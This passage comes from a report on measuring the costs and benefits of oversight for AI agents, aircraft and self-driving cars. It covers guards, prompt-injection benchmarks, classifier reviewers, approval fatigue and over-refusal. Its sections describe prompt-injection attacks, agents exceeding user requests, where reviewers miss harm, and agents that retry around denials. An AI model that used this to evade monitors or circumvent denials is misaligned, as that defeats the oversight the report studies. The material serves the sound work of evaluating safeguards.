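When a car is heading for an obstacle, a guard that only blocks the next steering command can cause the crash. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a guard called ReGuard that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. For each situation, ReGuard learns a value that measures how close the system will come to failure if the best possible actions follow. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. An intervention is a time step at which the guard's action replaces the agent's.

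ReGuard would be a least restrictive filter if its learned values were exact, but they are approximate. In a driving simulation, it wrongly rejected just 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible, but detected only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery would fail.

Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a version of Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, that they had retrained for driving. Llama Guard stopped the simulated run when it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate of all the guards because these runs ended before the car crashed, but the car reached its destination no more often than with no guard. ReGuard had the highest success rate with each of the three language models that drove the car.

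In another test, the guard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by a second language model. Successful trips rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. About 10% of trips ended in neither success nor failure, compared with almost none before. The guard intervened at 62.1% of steps. Counting interventions alone would suggest a very high cost, but the driver failed most trips without the guard. Pandya and colleagues supplied the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured the guard's ability to persuade the driver but not its ability to choose the manoeuvre.

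A shopping test shows how a safety score can miss when an agent makes a task's result less useful to the user. The agent had to bring a cart below $50 by removing at most five items. With ReGuard, it succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for a larger model without that training. But the score depends only on the final total, so removing the one item the user needed counts the same as removing a luxury.

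Training ReGuard also requires a simulator that shows the consequences of each action. For a coding agent, a disposable copy of a repository could show the effects of deleting files, but not of sending an email or changing a live service.

### How benchmarks measure lost work

Benchmarks avoid most of the formal assumptions by checking what the agent has done at the end of a task. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. For example, an email might contain an instruction to send the user's security code to a stranger. The benchmark has 97 tasks in four simulated settings, including an office and a bank. Pairing each task with each of the attacker's goals in the same setting gives 629 security cases.

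The benchmark reports three scores:

- **Benign utility:** the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate:** the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

All three measures are necessary. A guard that ends the run whenever it finds an injection could reduce attack success to zero and lose no benign utility, but its utility under attack would also be zero, so anyone who could send the user an email could stop the agent's work. Attack success can also be low because the agent is incapable. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too. A guard that damages the agent's abilities could therefore appear to improve security.

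CaMeL, a defence tested on AgentDojo, restores some of the formal assumptions by changing how the agent works. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes, one language model writes a plan using only the user's request, and a second model reads untrusted data but can't use tools. A program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a written policy before each tool call. The program might refuse to send a file to an address that came from an untrusted web page, however the attacker worded the instruction.

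CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports a "comparatively modest utility cost" and says the cost should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The cost probably depends heavily on the task. A request to pay a named bill is easy to plan in advance, but "do whatever this email asks" is not, because the steps are in the untrusted data. Coding agents often choose their next command after reading an error message, so AgentDojo's results may understate the cost for coding.

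AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful and harmless tasks, helps to distinguish work lost to refusals from work lost to failed attempts. It scores a refused task as zero and also reports the average score for tasks that the agent didn't refuse. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found that every defence it tested raised the refusal rate on harmless tasks, and that much of the lost score came from refusals rather than failed attempts.

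The same paper combines the two goals into one number, the harmonic mean of the harmless-task score and 1 minus the harm score. A guard that blocks everything gets zero, as it should. A guard that preserves all harmless work but leaves a harm score of 0.5 gets 0.67, and so does a guard that prevents all harm but preserves only half the harmless work. Those two guards are equally good only under one particular weighting of harm against lost work.

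### Why false blocks and lost tasks can diverge

In some tests, a false block ends the whole task. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured false-positive rates and task completion for household agents. One agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks with no guard. If every false block ends a task, and blocks are equally likely on tasks the agent would have completed and tasks it would have failed, its completion rate with a guard should be 61.87% × (1 − false-positive rate). The last column applies this formula.

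| Guard | False-positive rate | Actual completion | Predicted completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, checking what the robot perceives | 2.68% | 59.20% | 60.21% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan with an image | 18.12% | 50.67% | 50.66% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan as text only | 26.76% | 45.15% | 45.31% |

The close match suggests that these agents rarely recovered from a false block. Adding the image helped harmless tasks but also let more attacks through. Guards also added latency, and the slowest, RoboSafe, had more than four times the latency of another guard, MADRA.

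Blocking an agent's work does less harm when the work would have failed anyway. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) tested guards on groups of language models that debate a question before answering. On programming problems, a language model acting as judge flagged 51% of harmless debates and reduced accuracy by 24.4 points. A guard that had the models check themselves flagged 22% and reduced accuracy by 6.1 points, about half as much per flagged debate. On a general-knowledge test, the judge flagged more debates (54%) but reduced accuracy less, because the models had fewer correct answers to lose.

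For longer tasks, the number of actions and the chance of recovery matter more than the false-block rate itself. Let *f* be the chance that the guard blocks a harmless action, *e* the chance that a block ends the task, and *n* the number of actions. If blocks are independent, the share of otherwise successful tasks that the guard ruins is

1 − (1 − *fe*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A guard with a false-block rate of 2% ruins 64% of 50-action tasks if every block is final, but only 5% if the agent finds another route 95% of the time. It ruins 10% of five-action tasks if every block is final. The same false-block rate can therefore cause very different losses of work, depending on the length of the task and how often the agent recovers.

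Blocks on the same task are often not independent. If a guard blocks an action because of the user's goal, it will also block the agent's retries. The log then contains several false blocks for one lost task.

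## Records from aircraft and self-driving cars

Fighter aircraft and self-driving cars provide records of overrides during real work rather than on tasks designed as tests. In the aircraft, the agent is a human pilot and the overseer is a program that can take the controls. In a self-driving car under test, the agent is the driving program and the overseer is a person in the driver's seat who can take over.

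### Why avoiding collisions comes third

A pilot who is disoriented, or who has passed out in a tight turn, can fly a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list its three requirements in order of priority:

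1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Under the first requirement, the system acts only if it is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse (Skoog, 2009, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, NASA flight-test slides).

Putting the mission above avoiding a crash can prevent more crashes, even though a crash is far worse than an interrupted manoeuvre, because pilots can switch off a system that annoys them. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of ground collisions and never annoys pilots, while a more cautious version would prevent 99.5% while on but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off on 5% of flights. If the risk is the same on every flight, the cautious version prevents only about 94.5% of collisions.

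Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of these systems, because pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings. Warnings also don't help a pilot who is unconscious.

The designers set a limit on interference and sought as much protection as possible within it. With this ranking, they did not have to state how many interrupted manoeuvres are worth one aircraft, but they still had to define what counts as interference.

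### Measuring a nuisance in seconds

The Auto GCAS engineers defined a nuisance by available reaction time, the time left before it would be too late to start a recovery. Earlier projects had used the aircraft's height above the ground.

The same height leaves less time to recover at higher speeds. Suppose an overseer always pulls an aircraft up when it is 300 metres above the last point at which recovery is possible. If the aircraft were descending at 50 metres per second, the pilot would still have had 6 seconds to spare and would probably be annoyed by the override. At 250 metres per second, the pilot would have had only 1.2 seconds.

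To find out how early an automatic recovery could begin without seeming premature, the engineers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own comfort threshold. The pilots then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. From these flights, the engineers determined the earliest automatic recovery that pilots would accept. The time between that point and the last moment at which a recovery would still work is called the nuisance budget.

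The nuisance budget also limits how inaccurate the system can be. Suppose the budget is 1.5 seconds. If errors in the aircraft's position, the terrain map and the autopilot can shift the recovery by up to half a second either way, engineers can aim for the middle of the window and always stay inside it. If the errors can reach one second either way, some recoveries will come too early or too late. The ranking implies that engineers should accept some loss of protection before more nuisances.

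The test flights covered dives of up to 90 degrees and speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum. According to Skoog, crews began collision tests with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time, then reduced it to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they reached their comfort threshold. Crews made other flights specifically to look for nuisances, including in realistic operations.

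Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to their trust in the system. The pilots wanted an automatic recovery to be timely and aggressive, using much of the aircraft's manoeuvring capability. A filter that made the smallest possible change at each moment might start earlier and correct more gently, which these pilots would probably find more annoying. However, the interviews were qualitative, and test pilots who know a system well may not react like pilots in ordinary squadrons.

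A definition based on timing also leaves out some kinds of interference. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which evaluates a NASA system on a general aviation aeroplane, defines a nuisance as any inappropriate intervention or inhibition. This broader definition would include a pull-up that came at the right time but interrupted something more important.

### What the count of saves leaves out

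The tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. This is strong evidence that the recovery works when a crash is imminent, although the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.2%.

The system entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, and by 2016 more than 600 of them had it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. That is about one aircraft every seven months. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy was about to fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

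These saves are easier to judge than most prevented harms because the system acts at the last instant, when a pilot who has not yet reacted has almost no time left to do so. If an overseer acted ten seconds earlier, it would be much less clear whether the pilot would have recovered alone.

Counting saves doesn't show how many pull-ups were needless, so it can't confirm that the nuisance limit holds in service. Confirming that would require a count of all automatic recoveries, with the pilot's judgement of each. The test programme did lead to some adjustments. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports changes since 2010 to trajectory predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers, which both widened protection and reduced the potential for nuisances.

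Pilots could also offset some of the saves by taking more risks. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes Auto GCAS will always work may fly more aggressively. The cockpit display shows two arrows that move toward each other as a possible crash approaches. Test pilots said this helped them anticipate an override, but the arrows could also help a pilot fly closer to the ground on purpose.

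Delaying an overseer's deployment to reduce nuisance interventions also does harm. By 2009, Skoog had counted seven accidents and five deaths since the project began that the system could have prevented.

### Choosing when to alert an airline pilot

Airliners carry a different system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Unlike Auto GCAS, it leaves the pilot to carry out the manoeuvre. In questionnaires from the early 1990s, pilots said they had deliberately not followed about a quarter of its commands. An alert that the pilot ignores still takes up the pilot's attention, even though it isn't an override.

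Engineers evaluate an aircraft collision avoidance system on many simulated encounters. They measure how often near collisions happen with and without the system, and how often it alerts. Both measures are necessary because a system could reduce collisions by alerting at every distant aircraft, but pilots would soon ignore the alerts.

ACAS X, a newer family of systems, combines the two in one calculation. Its designers assign costs to near collisions, to alerts and to reversals, in which the system changes its instruction from climb to descend or vice versa. A program works backwards from the possible ends of an encounter to find the choice with the lowest expected total cost in each situation. The system can therefore compare alerting now with waiting to see what the other aircraft does.

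Suppose, for example, that a near collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 100. Alerting now would leave a 0.1% risk of a near collision, for an expected cost of 100 + 10 = 110. If the system waits, the other aircraft has an 80% chance of turning away. Otherwise the system will have to alert later, with a 1% risk remaining. The expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × (100 + 100) = 40, so the system waits.

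If an alert cost only 10, alerting now would cost 20 and waiting would cost 22, so the system would alert immediately. If there were also a 10% chance that the early command would need reversing, and a reversal cost 50, alerting now would cost 25, so waiting would again be better.

In this example, waiting avoids 80% of the alerts but doubles the risk of a near collision from 0.1% to 0.2%. Setting the alert cost is therefore a judgement about safety as well as convenience. Designers can simulate different values before any pilot hears an alert, much as the Auto GCAS team set its nuisance limit before the system entered service.

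### What miles per takeover measures

The best-known measure of overrides in self-driving cars has been miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is a switch out of automated driving. California formerly required companies that tested these cars on public roads to report disengagements every year. For Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, the distance between disengagements of one type, "immediate manual control", rose from 785 miles in late 2014 to 5,318 miles in late 2015, according to a report quoted in Automotive Fleet.

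A rise like that could mean that the car made fewer errors, or that the drivers became less cautious or less attentive. In the invented example below, three drivers supervise identical cars for 100,000 miles each. Each car makes 10 dangerous errors and does 90 harmless things that look odd.

| Driver | Takeovers at dangerous errors | Takeovers at harmless moments | Missed errors | Miles per takeover |
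|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Cautious | 10 | 90 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Inattentive | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10,000 |

The inattentive driver has the best score and the worst safety record. The cautious driver's score is a fifth of the accurate driver's, although both prevent the same harm. A raw count of takeovers therefore depends on the overseer's caution as well as the agent's errors, and it also improves when the overseer misses an error.

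Miles per takeover also depends on the route. Suppose a car needs a takeover once every 2,000 miles in a city and once every 20,000 miles on a motorway. If the company reduces the share of city driving from 80% to 20%, miles per takeover rises from about 2,400 to about 7,100 with no change to the car or the driver.

Knowing the cause of each disengagement helps only a little. DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* attributes about 75% of disengagements to errors in how the automated system perceived its surroundings, located itself or controlled the car. But these errors can be harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many takeovers prevented a crash.

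People also disagreed about what the old rule covered. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. But Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, say that some California regulations used "disengagement" more narrowly, to mean only certain safety-relevant ones. Companies that read the rule differently could report very different numbers for the same driving.

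### California's change of measure

California has replaced disengagement reports under new rules, which the California DMV announced on April 28, 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must report each time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from driving reliably.

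The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* makes these reports monthly, starting 120 days after the regulations take effect. Each report must give the time, place and causes of the failure. Companies must include every such failure, even if their simulations predict that the car would have avoided a crash anyway.

The California DMV says it dropped disengagement reports because they did not provide meaningful safety insights. Commenters on the draft had argued that the reports included many routine deactivations with no bearing on safety. The new measure should be better for regulators judging a car's reliability, but it is worse for measuring the cost of oversight, because precautionary takeovers no longer appear in the state's records.

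The change also doesn't entirely separate the car's errors from the driver's caution, because someone still has to decide whether a takeover was a response to a failure. If a driver steps in because the car waits too long to brake for a cyclist, one company might call this degraded performance, while another might say the software was working normally and the driver was being careful. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) lists "actions of other road users" among nine possible causes, so a failure can start outside the car. Companies also have to submit a year of these figures when they apply to test without a driver, which gives them a reason to classify doubtful cases as precautions.

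The new rules also require companies to report hard braking, miles travelled and cases in which a driverless car becomes immobilised. These reports may reveal a car that avoids failures by driving too cautiously. A car that stops in every uncertain situation could have few crashes, but it would block traffic and strand its passengers.

### Simulating what would have happened

Schwall and colleagues at Waymo tried to find out which takeovers had prevented a collision. They analysed 6.1 million miles that Waymo cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained drivers ready to take over, and 65,000 miles without a driver from January 2019 to September 2020.

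For each takeover, they simulated the next few seconds as if the driver had done nothing:

1. They started the simulated car from its real position and speed just before the takeover, with the recorded sensor data and the same software version that the real car was using.
2. They compared its simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users. If the paths did not overlap, they counted no contact.
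3. If the paths did overlap, they replaced the other road user's recorded path with a prediction from a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If there was still contact, they estimated its severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The third step is necessary because other people would have responded to what the car did. In one hypothetical case, the car starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, but its driver takes over and keeps going, so the vehicle behind never brakes. If the simulated car slows down while the vehicle behind follows its recorded path, the two collide in the simulation, although a real driver would probably have braked.

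The cars had 20 actual contacts, and the simulations added 27 that the takeovers had prevented. In two of the actual contacts, the simulation showed a worse impact without the takeover, so Schwall and colleagues counted the simulated version instead. Their published total is therefore 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. Only one of the 47 involved a car without a driver.

| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
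|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Possible minor injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Possible minor injury, with an airbag | 3 | 5 |

The simulated contacts tended to be more severe than the actual ones. Of the 29 simulated contacts, 13 (45%) were hard enough to risk an injury, compared with 4 of the 18 actual contacts (22%). Counting only real collisions would have missed much of the danger the drivers prevented.

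More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Together with the 27 prevented contacts, this implies at least 27,000 takeovers, or an average of at least one every 226 miles. Google's figure for 2015 was 5,318 miles, more than 20 times as high. The gap doesn't show that the cars got worse, because Schwall and colleagues counted every switch out of automated driving, including the many that had nothing to do with safety.

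The 99.9% also doesn't mean that almost every takeover was a mistake, because taking the wheel for a few seconds is much less harmful than a crash, and many takeovers weren't meant to prevent one. The simulations measure the benefit of takeovers but not their drawbacks, such as trip delays or passenger discomfort.

### How much depends on the simulated people

The estimate of 29 depends on Waymo's own models of other road users, which its engineers calibrated on records of real collisions and near-collisions. For simplicity, each model gives a single response to a given situation, although real people's responses vary. That variation can matter a great deal when the outcome depends on a fraction of a second.

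For example, suppose 90% of drivers would brake in time to avoid hitting the car and 10% would not. A model of a typical driver would predict no contacts in 100 such takeovers, while the expected number is 10. If the situation were slightly harder and only 40% of drivers could stop in time, the model would predict 100 contacts, while the expected number is 60. Schwall and colleagues suggest improving the method by assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes.

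The procedure also models the other person's response only when the recorded paths overlap. This can remove a predicted collision, but it can't add one that the person's reaction to the simulated car might have caused when the paths don't overlap. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some events with no simulated contact could have become real collisions, for instance if another driver had been distracted.

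The engineers had to judge some cases separately. One night, a vehicle in the wrong lane came towards a Waymo car. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 miles per hour. The engineers assumed that the other driver would not swerve or brake, because someone driving in the wrong lane was probably impaired or very tired. This assumption is reasonable, but a different one could have turned one of the most severe simulated collisions into a near miss.

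These uncertainties make the results more useful for finding faults than for stating an exact collision rate. Engineers can replay a takeover with improved software to see whether the car now handles it better. But Schwall and colleagues used only the 2019 software for the published results. Testing the newest version on the same events could have been misleading, because Waymo had already used those events to improve it.

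*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo also uses estimated collision rates from such simulations when deciding whether its cars are ready to drive without a person. It combines them with other evidence, including tests on closed courses, partly because even 6.1 million miles of driving provide little information about rare, severe crashes. The data contain no such crashes, actual or simulated, which is consistent with a true rate as high as about one every 2 million miles.

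## Records and user studies from coding agents

Coding agents leave fuller records of overrides than cars do, because a program can log every proposed action as text, along with the overseer's decision. The overseer answering permission prompts may be a person or a second model, so developers can compare the two on the same actions. Most of the published figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the agents.

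### One set of actions, several rates

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and its access to the network. In the default mode, the user has to approve any action that goes beyond these limits. Auto-review gives that decision to a second agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

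- 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- 720 actions needed to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7.
- After 4 of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

The apparent cost of those seven denials depends on the denominator. The last row of the table assumes sessions of 200 actions with at most one denial each.

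| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed actions that the reviewer denied | 7/720 | 0.97% |
| All actions that the reviewer denied | 7/10,000 | 0.07% |
| All actions that ended in a stop for the user | 3/10,000 | 0.03% |
| Denials that ended in a stop for the user | 3/7 | 43% |
| Sessions with a denial | 7/50 | 14% |

Trębacz and colleagues report approval rates of 99.1% for reviewed actions and 99.93% for all actions, close to the figures in the first two rows. A user who starts a long job and leaves it running would probably care more about the last row.

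The first rate also changes with the sandbox settings. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, advises users to let common safe commands run without review. If a team did this for 360 of the 713 approved actions, the denial rate among reviewed actions would double to 1.9%, even though the number of denials would still be seven.

None of these figures is a false-block rate. Some of the seven denied actions may have been dangerous, and some of the 713 approved ones may have done harm. Trębacz and colleagues measured the approval rate on actions that users had already approved, so the rate shows how often the reviewer agrees with users, and a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Users' appeals against denials would be more informative. After a denial, a user can approve that exact action for one retry, and the reviewer takes the approval into account. Trębacz and colleagues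 monitor how often users do this, but their published results don't include a count.

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer's ability to catch harm on artificial cases, because real traffic contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent went dangerously beyond the user's request. It denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection, or 90.2% if the test included destructive deletions and data tampering. The researchers consider most of the additional actions it missed too minor to block.

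In a third test, the reviewer caught 96.1% of harmful runs, but by an easier standard, since a run counted as caught if the reviewer rejected any action in it. A reviewer that caught only half of all harmful actions would catch 97% of runs that contained five of them, if its errors were independent. Some of the harm might also occur before the first rejection. The reviewer never sees actions inside the sandbox, so these rates exclude any harm the agent does there.

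### Fewer false blocks, more missed harm

Anthropic's equivalent is auto mode, the automatic overseer from the branch example. It uses a classifier model to evaluate actions in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the flagged actions and allows those it classifies as acceptable.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that adding the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The second stage can only release actions the first stage blocked, so it cannot reduce missed harm. The 17% is imprecise, since nine misses out of 52 are consistent with a true rate between about 9% and 30%.

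Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage avoids about 81 false blocks per 1,000 actions and lets through 0.104 more dangerous actions, or about 780 false blocks avoided for each additional dangerous action missed. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the ratio is about 7,800 to one. Either tradeoff might be acceptable for an experimental repository but not for a company's only customer database. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

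In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes proposed for a shared repository), the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the repository's history, which the request doesn't clearly give.

### Why a retry matters more than the error rate

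A false-block rate of 0.4% can still affect most long sessions. If a session has 200 checked actions, all harmless, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996<sup>200</sup>, or 55%. Such a session would average 0.8 false blocks, compared with 17 for the first stage alone.

After a block, Claude Code lets the agent try something else, so the share of sessions that fail depends on how often the agent recovers from false blocks. If it never recovered, more than half of these sessions would fail. If it recovered from half of false blocks, 33% would fail, and if it recovered from 95%, about 4% would. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials, although that figure includes denials of actions that really were dangerous.

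Retries also give an agent more chances to reach the same harmful result by another route. OpenAI therefore instructs Codex not to work around a denial, and interrupts it after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. If false blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, the chance that any three actions in a row would all be falsely blocked would be about one in 16 million. When an agent reaches this limit, the denials are therefore almost certainly related, perhaps because the agent keeps trying versions of the same action.

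Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, have included a denial since mid-May 2026. If every denial were false and independent, a false-block rate of 0.4% would produce this figure with about 26 checked actions per session. The same rate could also produce it with longer sessions if the denials clustered in a few of them. The figure alone doesn't show how many denials were correct, though Vorwerck presents it as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate work.

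### What people catch when they approve by hand

In the August 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers described earlier, Anthropic found that the testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while its classifier blocked 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

A system that required approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

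The study measured only the share of dangerous actions each overseer caught, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It doesn't give a false-block rate for either overseer. The testers also had less to lose than most users, because they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show whether they are careless, because an attentive person would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were acceptable. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This could mean that users think harder about plans, or that plans need changing more often than single commands do. The tester study is better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew that every planted command was dangerous.

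### How needless prompts reduce later safety

The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% as prompts accumulated, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The likely reason is approval fatigue, in which people approve many harmless commands and then begin to approve without reading. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

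The earlier threshold calculation can include this effect. Suppose 50 needless prompts do cause the whole 12-point fall, and there is a 1% chance that the agent will later propose an action that would do 1,000 units of harm. The prompts then add 0.12 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1.2 units of expected harm. If each prompt also takes up 1 unit of attention, the attention losses total 50 units, far more than the loss from reduced vigilance. The vigilance loss would be larger only if the later harm were more than 40 times as likely or as large.

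The greater danger may be that people turn off the prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and almost all of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". Logs show almost no interruptions for these users, who also have almost no oversight.

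*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not its contents. Reports of failures can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, but they do show that adding prompts helps little if people can't understand them.

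Approval logs are therefore a poor record of what people want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. This matters for training an overseer on past approvals, since an overseer that approved everything would agree with Claude Code's users 97% of the time.

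### Ignored alerts in clinics

Hospitals and clinics have a longer record of the same problem. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous interaction, and the doctor can dismiss the warning. Medical papers call this dismissal an "override", although here the doctor is the agent and the software is the overseer. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital dismissed 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. Many dismissals are justified, since the doctor may already know about the interaction and be monitoring the patient.

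Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for the causes of alert fatigue in three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. They studied drug alerts and reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

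A 30% fall in the acceptance rate with each extra reminder is large enough to reduce the total number of reminders that clinicians accept. Suppose clinicians accept 20% of reminders when there are three per visit, an average of 0.60 per visit. With four, they would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five, 9.8%, or 0.49 per visit. These figures assume that the extra reminders cause the fall. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians in existing records, so some of the difference may come from the clinicians' patients or habits.

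Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, and clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. The problem therefore seems to be too many alerts at once and too many repeats, more than long exposure or a heavy workload. If the same is true of coding agents, redesigning the prompt would help less than removing needless and repeated prompts, such as those created when an agent retries a refused command five times.

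### Fewer prompts without much less work

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured people's time as well as the number of prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them (overreach).

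One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approves every action | Model refers some actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
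| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Time per prompt | 7.9 seconds | 12.0 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had 39% fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but spent only 9% less time, and the time difference could be due to chance. They spent part of that time writing the rules. In the second group, the model removed mainly easy decisions, and the ten that remained included all seven cases of overreach. Counting prompts can therefore exaggerate how much work an overseer saves.

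The rules gave less protection mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Completion of the necessary actions stayed high in all three groups, so the differences in blocking don't come from one group refusing more of everything. After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited additional participants for the third group only, which weakens the comparison.

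Even the participants in Yan's study who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, which were written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were outside the task. Those conditions should produce less fatigue, but the two studies also differ in their participants and tasks.

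The studies also define a miss differently. Yan counts any approved overreach as a failure to block, even if the participant was happy with it. For example, 30 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few users would consider harmful.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

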